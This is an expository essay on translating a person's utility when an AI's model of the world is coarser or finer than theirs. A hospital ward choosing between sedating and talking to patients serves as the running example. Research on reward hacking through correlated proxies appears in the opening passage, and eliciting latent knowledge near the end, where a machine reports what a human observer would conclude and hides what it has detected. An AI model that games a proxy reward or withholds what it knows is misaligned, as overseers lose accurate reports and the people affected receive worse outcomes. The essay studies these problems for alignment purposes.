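The translated utility resembles a correlated proxy, which *Correlated Proxies* (Laidlaw, Singhal and Dragan, 2024) defines as a reward that correlates with the true reward across the states and actions that some base policy produces. The paper defines reward hacking as optimising such a proxy and getting less true reward than the base policy did. On the ward, the correlation between being alert and being calm is 0.10 under current practice and −0.42 under routine sedation.

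The experiments cover traffic control, pandemic policy, blood glucose and language models trained on human feedback. In the traffic simulation, average speed is the proxy and total commuting time determines the true reward. The two rewards correlate when the automated cars drive much as people do. When a learning algorithm optimises speed, the correlation breaks down and the true reward falls below its starting level. The same happens in the other environments.

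Laidlaw and colleagues' remedy is to subtract a penalty that grows as the new policy's visits to states and actions diverge from the base policy's. They measure this divergence with χ², the sum of μ²/μ₀ over all state-action pairs, minus 1, where μ and μ₀ are the visit frequencies of the new and base policies. They prove a lower bound on the improvement in true reward when the penalty is suitably chosen. The method improved on the base policy in every environment they tested.

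Liu, Sun and Zheng (2026), in *Robust Optimization for Mitigating Reward Hacking with Correlated Proxies*, plan for the worst true reward that is compatible with a given correlation r. Let E be the new policy's average proxy reward, on a scale where the base policy has mean 0 and standard deviation 1. The change in true reward, in standard deviations, is then at least

r E − √(1 − r²) √(χ² − E²).

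For the four patient states, with current practice as the base policy, this bound allows routine sedation to lower expected utility by as much as 0.77. A planner that follows the bound would therefore keep current practice, even though routine sedation actually raises expected utility by 0.22. The bound is so pessimistic because it covers every reward with the right correlation, mean and spread, including rewards that heavily penalize sedation.

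The bound doesn't apply if a new policy reaches states that the base policy never visited. Liu and colleagues point out that the correlation places no limit on the reward in such states, so the worst case is arbitrarily bad. The translation fails for the same reason. If a ward has never sedated anyone, the share of sedated patients in its records who were calm is 0/0, which is undefined.

### de Blanc's search for matching structure

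Another approach avoids these frequencies by comparing how the two models work. De Blanc considers an agent whose model has hidden states, a table of transition probabilities for each action x, and a table giving the probability of each sensory reading in each state. These tables are T₀ˣ and A₀ in the old model and T₁ˣ and A₁ in the new one. Both models have the same actions and possible readings.

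The method looks for two stochastic maps, each of which assigns every state in one model a probability distribution over states in the other. The map φ goes from new states to old ones. The map from old to new is written φ⁻¹ by de Blanc, although it need not be a true inverse. Both maps should depend only on the models' structure, not on the names of the states. They should match the models exactly if the structures are identical, and approximately if the structures are nearly identical.

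To score a pair of maps, de Blanc uses each model to simulate the other. Starting from a new state, we can translate it into old states, apply the old model's transitions for an action, and translate the result back. This should give nearly the same probabilities as the new model. The search minimises

Σₓ [ D(T₁ˣ ‖ φ⁻¹T₀ˣφ) + D(T₀ˣ ‖ φT₁ˣφ⁻¹) ] + D(A₁ ‖ A₀φ) + D(A₀ ‖ A₁φ⁻¹),

where D adds up the KL divergences for all starting states. The last two terms compare the sensory readings. (The printed formula has an extra map in each of them, but the text describes them as they appear here.)

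In de Blanc's corridor, where four places turn out to be five and the goal is the right end, the agent can move left or right, and stays put if it tries to move past an end. It can see only whether it is at the left end, at the right end or in between. A simple hill-climbing program, which makes small changes to the maps as long as the score improves, found several local optima. These are the best maps from ten runs, with each column adding up to about 1:

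| φ, from new to old | New 1 | New 2 | New 3 | New 4 | New 5 |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Old 1 | 1 | 0 | 0 | 0 | 0 |
| Old 2 | 0 | 1 | 0.503 | 0 | 0 |
| Old 3 | 0 | 0 | 0.496 | 1 | 0 |
| Old 4 | 0 | 0 | 0 | 0 | 1 |

| φ⁻¹, from old to new | Old 1 | Old 2 | Old 3 | Old 4 |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| New 1 | 1 | 0.014 | 0.001 | 0 |
| New 2 | 0 | 0.715 | 0 | 0 |
| New 3 | 0 | 0.270 | 0.283 | 0 |
| New 4 | 0 | 0 | 0.715 | 0 |
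| New 5 | 0 | 0 | 0 | 1 |

The utility of a new place is the average utility of the old places it maps to. Only the new right end maps to the old right end, so it alone is worth 1. The goal would have been harder to translate if the agent had wanted to stand in the second of the four old places, because the second new place would then be worth 1 and the middle one 0.503.

de Blanc observes that applying one map and then the other nearly recovers the starting place. This is true when we start from an old place, which comes back to itself with a probability of at least 0.85. From the new model, the ends are recovered reliably, but the middle place comes back to itself with a probability of only 0.276 and lands on each neighbour more often than that. The old model has no middle place, so translating into it loses that information.

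The score doesn't include utilities, so an error about a place the agent cares about counts no more than the same error elsewhere. The score also weights every starting state equally, however often the agent visits it, so the maps don't depend on past behaviour in the way the ward's translation did.

The drawback is that models can have the same structure but describe different things. Suppose the ward's only actions are to sedate and to wait, and the two models share no sensory readings that distinguish their states. In the carer's model, sedating moves an agitated patient to "calm" with probability 0.9. In the machine's, it moves an alert patient to "sedated" with probability 0.9. Waiting changes nothing, and patients who are already calm or sedated stay that way. Because the structures are identical, mapping "sedated" to "calm" and "alert" to "agitated" gets a perfect score. The translated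 utility is then 1 for sedated patients and 0 for alert ones, whatever the ward's records show about their moods.

Shared sensory readings could prevent this mistake. De Blanc rejects defining utility on the readings themselves, even though they don't change when the agent replaces its model, because the people who build an agent care about its effects on the world, and the readings are only a proxy for those effects. He presents the search as a starting point because the method is ad hoc and too slow for large models.

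### When one model's concept determines another's

Sometimes an exact translation exists even though neither model refines the other. In *Natural Latents*, Wentworth and Lorell (2025) consider two agents, Alice and Bob, who make the same predictions about some observations but explain them with different latent variables (variables they infer instead of observing). They ask when Alice can be sure that her latent variable is a function of Bob's, whatever variable he uses.

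Both agents' variables must satisfy mediation, which means that the observations are independent of each other given the variable. Alice's variable must also satisfy redundancy, which means that each observation alone is enough to determine it. The temperature of a gas in equilibrium satisfies both conditions. We can determine the temperature from any large enough piece of the gas, and the detailed states of distant pieces are independent given the temperature.

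These conditions are sufficient because Bob's variable must account for any information that two observations share. If each observation alone determines Alice's variable, Bob's variable must determine it too. Redundancy is also necessary, because Bob could use one of the observations as his variable, which always satisfies mediation. His variable is then guaranteed to determine Alice's only if that observation alone does.

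On the ward, the observations might be the notes of a morning nurse and an evening nurse. If each set of notes revealed the patient's mood, and alertness explained every connection between the two sets, mood would be a function of alertness. The ward's records show that it isn't, so at least one of these conditions is false. For example, alertness alone may not explain why both nurses mention shouting.

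Wentworth and Lorell also prove an approximate version, in which Alice's variable is nearly certain given Bob's. The ward doesn't come close to meeting this condition either. Under current practice, the uncertainty about a patient's mood is 0.97 bits, and learning whether the patient is alert reduces it only to 0.96. A reliable translation would need a different machine variable, and even if we found one, we still wouldn't know how the carer values alertness.

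### Lang and Forré's model of a person's beliefs

The translations so far start from a utility someone has already stated. Lang and Forré (2025), in *Modeling Human Beliefs about AI Behavior for Scalable Oversight*, instead try to infer a person's values from their feedback, allowing that the person may misunderstand what they are judging.

They represent the person's ontology, the concepts in which the person's values are expressed, as a feature map. For each trajectory ξ, or course of events, the map λ gives the strength of every feature ω. The person's value for the trajectory is

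G(ξ) = Σ_ω λ(ξ)(ω) R(ω),

where R(ω) is how much the person likes or dislikes the feature. But people often see only part of what happened, or fail to understand what they see. So their feedback on an observation o uses ε(o), the features they believe are present:

feedback(o) = Σ_ω ε(o)(ω) R(ω).

Suppose the carer's features are "calm", with R equal to 1, and "drowsy", with R equal to −0.6. A calm but sedated patient is then worth 0.4, as in the refined utility. If the carer never notices drowsiness, they rate every calm patient 1. This feedback determines the value of "calm" but is compatible with any value for "drowsy".

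Lang and Forré use the term "ambiguity" for what remains undetermined. It consists of all the differences in value between trajectories that could come from rewards with no effect on the feedback. In one example, a person rates four pieces of code and misses a security flaw in one of them. A value function that rewards security flaws would fit the ratings equally well.

The ambiguity disappears if the features the person believes they have seen are varied enough. They are varied enough if the true features of every trajectory are a weighted sum of the believed features across the observations. In the code example, adding a fifth piece of code in which the person notices the flaw is enough, even if they still miss it in the other one, provided we know they missed it. Similarly, if the carer once recognises a calm patient as drowsy and gives a rating of 0.4, we can infer the −0.6 and apply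 it to patients whose drowsiness the carer missed.

All of this requires a correct model of the person's features and beliefs, which nobody has. Lang and Forré therefore ask when a different belief model can stand in for the true one. It must "cover" the true model, meaning that it can reproduce every combination of values and feedback that the true model allows. This holds if there is one linear translation Ψ from its features to the person's that works for both reality and belief:

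Ψ(λ̂(ξ)) = λ(ξ) for every trajectory, and Ψ(ε̂(o)) = ε(o) for every observation,

where λ̂ and ε̂ are the feature map and belief function of the substitute model. If the substitute also has no ambiguity, any rewards that fit the feedback in it give the person's true values. Nobody needs to know Ψ, as long as it exists.

The machine that tracks only alertness can't meet this condition. Its features are the same for a calm alert patient and an agitated alert one, so no Ψ can recover their different moods. A machine that tracked both mood and alertness could meet it, with a Ψ that ignores alertness. A linear translation therefore helps when the machine's features contain the person's, perhaps in a mixed-up form, but not when each model lacks something the other has.

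A covering model can also have more ambiguity than the true one. In Lang and Forré's example, a hand can press a button on a two-by-two grid. The person watching doesn't care whether the scene is mirrored, and from their position some mirror-image scenes look the same. A covering model that distinguishes these scenes could give one press a reward of 1 and its mirror image −1, and the feedback would not reveal the difference. The ambiguity disappears if the covering model must give mirror-image scenes equal rewards.

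This restriction allows only pulled-back utilities. It is reasonable for mirror images because we have good reason to think their orientation doesn't matter. For alert and sedated patients, it would remove the ambiguity by assuming that sedation doesn't matter.

### What a covering model would need in practice

Lang and Forré suggest using a large AI model's internal representations as the substitute's features. Many earlier studies have found that such models represent many human concepts linearly. Sparse autoencoders, for example, are networks that use a kind of linear translation to break these representations down into features people can interpret. But Ψ would be exact only if the AI model recognised everything the person values, including features the person can't detect.

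The harder task is to build ε̂, which must share the person's blind spots. Lang and Forré call this the most speculative part of their proposal and suggest three possibilities:

- Where the person's only disadvantage is missing information, give the AI model the same limited observations.
- Prompt or train it to interpret what it sees as a typical human evaluator would.
- Use an earlier, less capable version from its training.

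A prompt might change only what the model writes, while its internal representations still encode the flaw that the person missed. An earlier version of the model may also have blind spots, but not necessarily the same ones as the person.

With both functions, developers would fit a linear reward to the person's feedback using ε̂, then apply the same reward to full trajectories using λ̂. Lang and Forré haven't tested the proposal. It also assumes that the person's values are linear in the features and that the person can give exact ratings. If people only compare pairs of observations, their comparisons determine the ratings only up to an added constant, which can distort the inferred values when the total strength of the features varies between trajectories.

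The observations must also be clear enough that the person at least sometimes recognises each kind of problem that can occur. On the ward, that means showing the carer at least one patient whose drowsiness they can't miss.

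## Measures that leave the finer utility open

Nobody knows what value the carer would give "calm but sedated" until someone shows them a drowsy patient. Using the pulled-back utility means assuming that the value is 1. A measure can instead leave the value open and calculate regret for every number it might be.

As before, x is the unknown utility, and the regret of the coarse plan, to sedate, is max(0, 0.7 − 0.9x). Suppose x lies between 0 and 1. There are at least three ways to turn this regret into a single number.

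### Worst-case regret, expected regret and the value of learning x

Worst-case regret is the largest regret that a plan can have under any utility in a set U:

max over u in U of [ max_π J_u(π) − J_u(π_M) ],

where J_u is expected value under u, and π_M is still the plan that is best in the coarse model. Sedating does worst at x = 0, where it loses 0.7.

Expected regret requires a prior, a probability distribution over the utilities in the set. If every x between 0 and 1 is equally likely, the expected regret of sedating is

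∫₀^(7/9) (0.7 − 0.9x) dx = 0.7² / 1.8 ≈ 0.272.

The third number is the value of learning x before acting. Under this prior, x averages 0.5, so sedating has an expected value of 0.45 and a carer who can't find out more should talk, for 0.7. A carer who learns x first will switch to sedating if x is above 7/9. The expected gain from being able to switch is

∫_(7/9)^1 (0.9x − 0.7) dx = 0.2² / 1.8 ≈ 0.022.

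| Plan | Expected value | Worst-case regret | Expected regret |
|---|---|---|---|
| Sedate | 0.45 | 0.7 | 0.272 |
| Talk | 0.7 | 0.2 | 0.022 |

The value of learning x is the expected regret of the better plan, which is the 0.022 in the row for talking. The expected regret of sedating is 0.25 higher, the difference in expected value between the two plans. A carer who uses the prior can gain that 0.25 by talking instead of sedating, without asking anyone about x.

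The numbers differ because they measure different things. The 0.7 is the most a carer could lose by following the coarse plan, and the 0.272 is the average loss from following it, compared with knowing x. The 0.022 is the expected benefit of learning x for a carer who has already allowed for not knowing it, so it is a good guide to how much effort to spend on asking, but it doesn't show that merging the two calm states did little harm.

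In *Regret-based Reward Elicitation for Markov Decision Processes* (2012), Regan and Boutilier use worst-case regret to choose a plan as well as to judge one. They look for the plan that minimizes it, called the minimax-regret plan. Of the two pure plans, talking has the smaller worst-case regret, at 0.2. Their method also allows random choices. A carer who sedated two patients in nine at random and talked to the rest would lose at most 0.156, whatever x is.

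### Which mergers these measures count

Even if U contains every utility on the fine states, a merged distinction may not affect worst-case regret for a single fixed decision. Suppose x is no longer in question, and we instead split calm patients by the colour of their bedsheets, with white worth 1 and blue worth an unknown y between 0 and 1. If the treatments don't affect the sheets, the same share of calm patients has blue sheets after either one. Calm then has the same average value, c, after both treatments. Sedating is worth 0.9c and talking 0.7c, so sedating is never worse and its worst-case regret is zero. Le Cam's deficiency lets the decision vary as well as the utility, so we can't ignore sheet colour in this way when we use it.

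The measure has a problem when an action does change something trivial. For example, a drug might calm 90% of patients and leave them fully alert, on a ward where nurses give blue sheets to everyone who has taken it. If the utility of "calm on blue sheets" can be anything from 0 to 1, the calculation and all three numbers are the same as for sedation. The measure is then no better than total variation or information loss at distinguishing a change in sheet colour from a change in the patient's state of mind.

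The best reply is to treat worst-case regret as a screening test. A low figure shows that a merger can't matter much to this decision, whatever the person's values within the chosen range. For example, if the sedative made only one in ten calm patients drowsy, sedating would be worth at least 0.81 even at x = 0. The worst-case regret would then be zero, so nobody would need to ask about drowsiness before choosing. A high figure shows only that the question is worth considering.

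A smaller set of utilities can also separate alertness from sheet colour. Suppose someone can say that two kinds of calm differ in utility by at most b. The worst case for the coarse plan is then x = 1 − b, and its regret is

max(0, 0.9b − 0.2).

The worst-case regret is zero for any b up to 2/9, or about 0.22. If sheet colour could change the value of calm by at most 0.05, the merger of colours has a worst-case regret of zero. If alertness could change it by 0.6, the merger of alert and sedated patients has a worst-case regret of 0.34.

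Someone has to supply b, because the coarse utility doesn't contain it. But a rough limit is easier to give than an exact utility, and people other than the carer, such as patients who have taken the drug, can help choose it. The set could also contain every utility that fits the carer's past feedback (Lang and Forré's ambiguity), but this places no limit on x if the carer has never noticed drowsiness.

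### Model splintering

The concepts used to state a goal might themselves suggest a set of utilities. Stuart Armstrong, an AI safety researcher, uses the term "model splintering" for cases where the concepts behind someone's goals break down. In a 2022 podcast interview, AXRP's *Concept Extrapolation with Stuart Armstrong*, he mentions the ether, which physicists once thought filled space and later dropped from their theories.

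An earlier post, *Technical model refinement formalism*, gives formal definitions. A model consists of a set of features, a set of environments and a probability distribution. A better model refines it if there is a map q from environments in the new model to those in the old one. The map has to reach every old environment, but it may leave some new ones out. A "refactoring" of the old reward R is a new reward R* with

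R*(e) = R(q(e))

for each new environment e that the map covers. The reward splinters if it has no unique natural refactoring, where "natural" means that the extension meets some standard of simplicity.

This definition doesn't detect the lost distinction when applied directly to the patient. Here q is the abstraction map, which covers all three fine states, so the only refactoring is the pulled-back utility, and nothing splinters.

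The result changes if the map covers only the states that the carer knew when they wrote the utility. Suppose the ward had never used the sedative, so every calm patient had been alert. "Calm but sedated" then lies outside the map, and the old utility has at least two natural extensions. If the carer was rewarding quiet, x is 1. If the carer was rewarding patients' ability to talk about what is wrong, x might be 0. The reward splinters, and these two extensions form a small set of candidate utilities. Over this set, the worst-case regret is 0.7 for sedating and 0.2 for talking, both the same as over the whole interval.

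This approach can flag a problem before anyone has assigned a utility to the new state, so it is a useful signal that it is time to ask for one. However, it depends on a judgement about what counts as natural. If every sheet on the old ward was white, "calm on blue sheets" lies outside the map too. We have to decide that a preference for white sheets is an unnatural extension of a preference for calm, and the definition provides no standard for deciding this.

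### How much depends on the prior

A uniform prior over x is as much an assumption as any other prior, even if it looks neutral, and the results change a good deal with the range.

| Range of x, all values equally likely | Better plan | Expected regret of sedating | Value of learning x |
|---|---|---|---|
| 0 to 1 | Talk | 0.272 | 0.022 |
| 0.5 to 1 | Talk | 0.069 | 0.044 |
| 0.7 to 1 | Sedate | 0.009 | 0.009 |
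| 0 to 2 | Sedate | 0.136 | 0.136 |

Narrowing the range from 0–1 to 0.5–1 cuts the expected regret to a quarter but doubles the value of learning x. The narrower range makes the two plans almost equal in expected value, so learning x is more likely to change the choice.

The carer may be unable to justify any such prior, but choosing a plan requires less. Because the value of sedating is proportional to x, the carer needs to judge only whether the average of x is above 7/9. The value of learning x also depends on the shape of the distribution, so any estimate of it is less trustworthy.

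Behaviour can give some evidence about the average. Steele and Stefánsson point out that we can infer how someone values outcomes they can't yet describe by comparing their overall preference with their preferences given each outcome they can describe. Suppose a carer accepts 0.9 and 0.7, gives calm a utility of 1, and still prefers to talk. If they prefer this because they suspect the sedative might do something else, they are treating calm after the sedative as worth less than 7/9 on average. That doesn't tell us whether the suspicion is justified.

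### The value of value learning

In *Learning the Value of Value Learning* (2025), London and Mohseni ask when people should pause to refine their values before they act. They prove that refining has a positive expected value under fairly general conditions. The theorem extends older results about information, such as I. J. Good's 1967 proof that free information can't lower a rational agent's expected utility.

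The theorem uses Ethan Bolker's version of Jeffrey's decision theory, in which people can split any proposition, including one about an act, into more specific ones. London and Mohseni add a person who has considered only some of these propositions. The person refines an act A by splitting it into two more specific acts, "A and B₁" and "A and B₂". The person doesn't know in advance what utilities (u₁ and u₂) and probabilities (p₁ and p₂) they will assign to the two acts, but has a probability distribution over all four numbers.

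Two assumptions connect the coarse act to the finer ones. The Refinement Reflection Principle requires the present utility of A to equal its expected utility after refinement:

U(A) = E[ (p₁u₁ + p₂u₂) / (p₁ + p₂) ].

The other assumption is that the person is uncertain about the result, meaning that their distribution is continuous and gives u₁ = u₂ zero probability.

For an act that is currently the best available, or tied for best, the theorem shows that the expected value of the best act after refinement is strictly higher than that act's present value. This follows because the larger of two unequal numbers is greater than their weighted average, and by the reflection principle, the expectation of that average is the act's present value.

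Suppose a carer values sedating at 0.9, then notices that it could mean sedating by day or at night. They expect one of these to be worth 0.95 and the other 0.85, but don't yet know which. If they work out which is better and choose it, they gain 0.05. In London and Mohseni's own example, an arborist and a baker both want a rare orange. Once they notice that the arborist wants the seeds and the baker wants the rind, they find a way to divide it that both prefer to an ordinary split.

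The theorem assumes that refining itself loses no utility. If each refinement loses a fixed amount of utility and successive refinements bring smaller gains, it is best to continue until the next expected gain is less than that loss.

The expected gain measures what a person loses by staying with the coarse description when the finer propositions are acts they can choose between, as they are in the theorem. This is narrower than mismatch in general. "Calm and alert" and "calm but sedated" are outcomes rather than acts. A carer can choose to sedate a patient at night, but can't choose to give the sedative and have the patient stay alert. Learning x is useful to the carer only if it might lead them to talk instead.

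The gain can be zero when there is no choice between the finer propositions. Suppose the carer considers x equally likely to be anything from 0.8 to 1.2. The average is 1, which satisfies the reflection principle. But sedating is worth at least 0.72 for every x in that range, so no answer could change the plan. Good's theorem still applies, since it allows a gain of zero.

### Expecting to have the same values on average

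The reflection principle is a strong assumption about how people expect their values to develop. The uniform prior from 0 to 1 doesn't satisfy it, because the coarse utility of calm after the sedative is 1, while its expected utility after refinement is 0.5. If x can't be above 1, the two are equal only when the carer is certain that x is 1, which leaves nothing to learn. A uniform prior from 0 to 2 satisfies the principle, but it requires the carer to think that a drowsy patient might be much better off than an alert one.

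The principle also makes the coarse plan's expected regret equal to the value of learning x, because the coarse plan is the best plan under the prior when the expected value of each outcome equals its coarse utility. Both measures are 0.136 in the last row of the table. Under the prior from 0 to 1, they differ by 0.25 because the carer expects the coarse utility to be too high.

London and Mohseni intend the principle as a standard for rational people, so a carer who expects to lower their opinion of sedated calm ought to lower it now. That is good advice for anyone who has the expectation, but a carer who has never thought about drowsiness doesn't have it. Their utility of 1 for "calm" may be too high, as anyone who knew the drug could have predicted. The theorem gives such a carer a reason to reflect if they already think that reflection might reveal something. It doesn't give an outside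 observer a measure of what the coarse model left out, because the observer and the carer may have very different priors.

Steele and Stefánsson limit their similar principle, described earlier, to cases where only awareness changes. They argue that a more general version, which applies to preferences between options, protects people from a series of choices that guarantees a loss. When an experience might also change a person's fundamental values, they say the person should defer only to the possible future selves that he or she regards as more enlightened. This avoids deferring to a self whose judgement has got worse, but it requires people to decide in advance which changes would be improvements.

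### Asking the person

The obvious way to find x is to describe or show the distinction to the carer and ask. People find it hard to put exact numbers on how much they value things, so Regan and Boutilier use yes-or-no questions of the form "Is this worth at least b?" A carer can answer by comparing a patient who is certainly calm but sedated with a gamble in which the patient is calm and alert with probability b and otherwise agitated.

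For the patient, a single question with b = 7/9 is enough to determine which plan is better. Under the uniform prior, it is therefore worth the full 0.022, the same as learning x exactly. A question at b = 0.5, the midpoint of the range, is worth nothing under that prior, because a "no" confirms that talking is better, and a "yes" leaves x between 0.5 and 1, and talking still has the higher expected value over that range.

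Larger problems have many unknown utilities, and asking about all of them would take too long. Regan and Boutilier start with an upper and lower limit for each reward. They find the minimax-regret plan and the rival plan that would beat it by the most in the worst case. Then they multiply the width of each reward's range by how often either plan would collect that reward, and ask about the reward with the highest product. If the sedative left one patient in a hundred calm but feverish, a question about fever would have much lower priority than a question about drowsiness.

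In tests on 20 randomly generated problems, each with 50 unknown rewards, this rule led to a plan with no possible regret after fewer than 100 questions on average, although 68% of the original uncertainty about the rewards remained. Always asking about the widest range left only 16% of the uncertainty but reduced regret more slowly. In a problem about allocating computing resources to servers, with 900 combinations of state and action, the rule required questions about only 12% of them to bring regret almost to zero.

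*Minimax-Regret Querying on Side Effects for Safe Optimality* (Zhang, Durfee and Singh, 2018) deals with features the person never mentioned. In its example, a robot has to turn off a switch, and the quickest route crosses a clean carpet. Nobody has told the robot whether it may dirty the carpet, move the boxes or open the doors. It treats each of these features as off limits until the person gives permission, and has to decide which ones to ask about.

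A feature is relevant if some set of answers would make the robot's best permitted plan change it. To find the relevant features, the robot first works out what it would do if everything were allowed. It then forbids different combinations of the features that this plan would change, plans again, and repeats until no new features appear. In the example, the carpet, two boxes and one door are relevant, but a third box and another door are not, because no best plan would change them.

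If the robot can ask about only a few features, it chooses the group with the smallest worst-case regret compared with asking about any other group of the same size. In tests with ten carpets on a six-by-six grid, this did better than a quicker method that builds the group greedily. The advantage was greatest when many carpets were relevant and the robot could ask about only some of them. *Querying to Find a Safe Policy under Uncertain Safety Constraints*, a later paper by Zhang, Durfee and Singh, considers robots that have no plan known to be safe. The robot tries to find a safe plan, or prove that none exists, with as few questions as possible.

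On the ward, this rule would count alertness as relevant, because the sedative changes it, but not the colour of sheets that no treatment affects. The carers would talk to patients until someone said that drowsiness was acceptable. That default would have prevented the loss of 0.34 under the refined utility. But it would also rule out the harmless drug with the blue sheets until someone gave permission, and a yes-or-no permission can't express a value such as 0.4.

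All of these methods start from a list of states or features. The carer doesn't need to have thought of alertness, but whoever asks the questions must have thought of it and must know how each treatment affects it. The methods therefore work best when an adviser or a machine has the finer model and the person has the values.

### When the person can't see or understand the distinction

A carer watching the ward through a camera may be unable to tell a drowsy patient from a peaceful one. Asking about x can still work, because people can value things they can't see. They only need a description of the outcome and a way other than the camera to tell when it occurs, such as whether the patient answers a question.

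The problem is harder if only a machine can detect the difference. Its internal state might distinguish alert patients from sedated ones even though it reports only what a person watching the camera would conclude. Eliciting latent knowledge is the research problem of getting a machine to report what it has worked out instead of what a human observer would believe. If the machine's reports leave out drowsiness, nobody will know to ask about it.

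A person may also hear an accurate description and not understand it. They will probably still give an answer, but they will be valuing whatever they imagined. One remedy is to explain the distinction through its effects on things they already care about, such as whether the patient can consent to treatment or recognise a visitor. This covers only the value of alertness as a means to other things. Someone who would value alertness for itself may need to experience it directly, or rely on the judgement of people with similar values who have experienced it.

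### When asking changes the answer

The carer's answer might depend on which sedated patient they see first. Suppose they say 0.8 after seeing a peaceful one and 0.4 after seeing one who is struggling to speak. These answers fall on either side of 7/9, so they support different plans, and neither is clearly the value the carer held all along. London and Mohseni set this problem aside by assuming that the decision to refine does not itself change a person's beliefs. An adviser who wants a particular plan could influence the answer by choosing which patient to show first.

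The carer could see both patients before answering, which removes the effect of a one-sided introduction. If the answers still vary, we can treat them as a range and calculate the worst case again. With x anywhere from 0.4 to 0.8, sedating could lose 0.34 and talking could lose at most 0.02. Talking is clearly the safer choice, even though the carer's answers differ on which plan is better.
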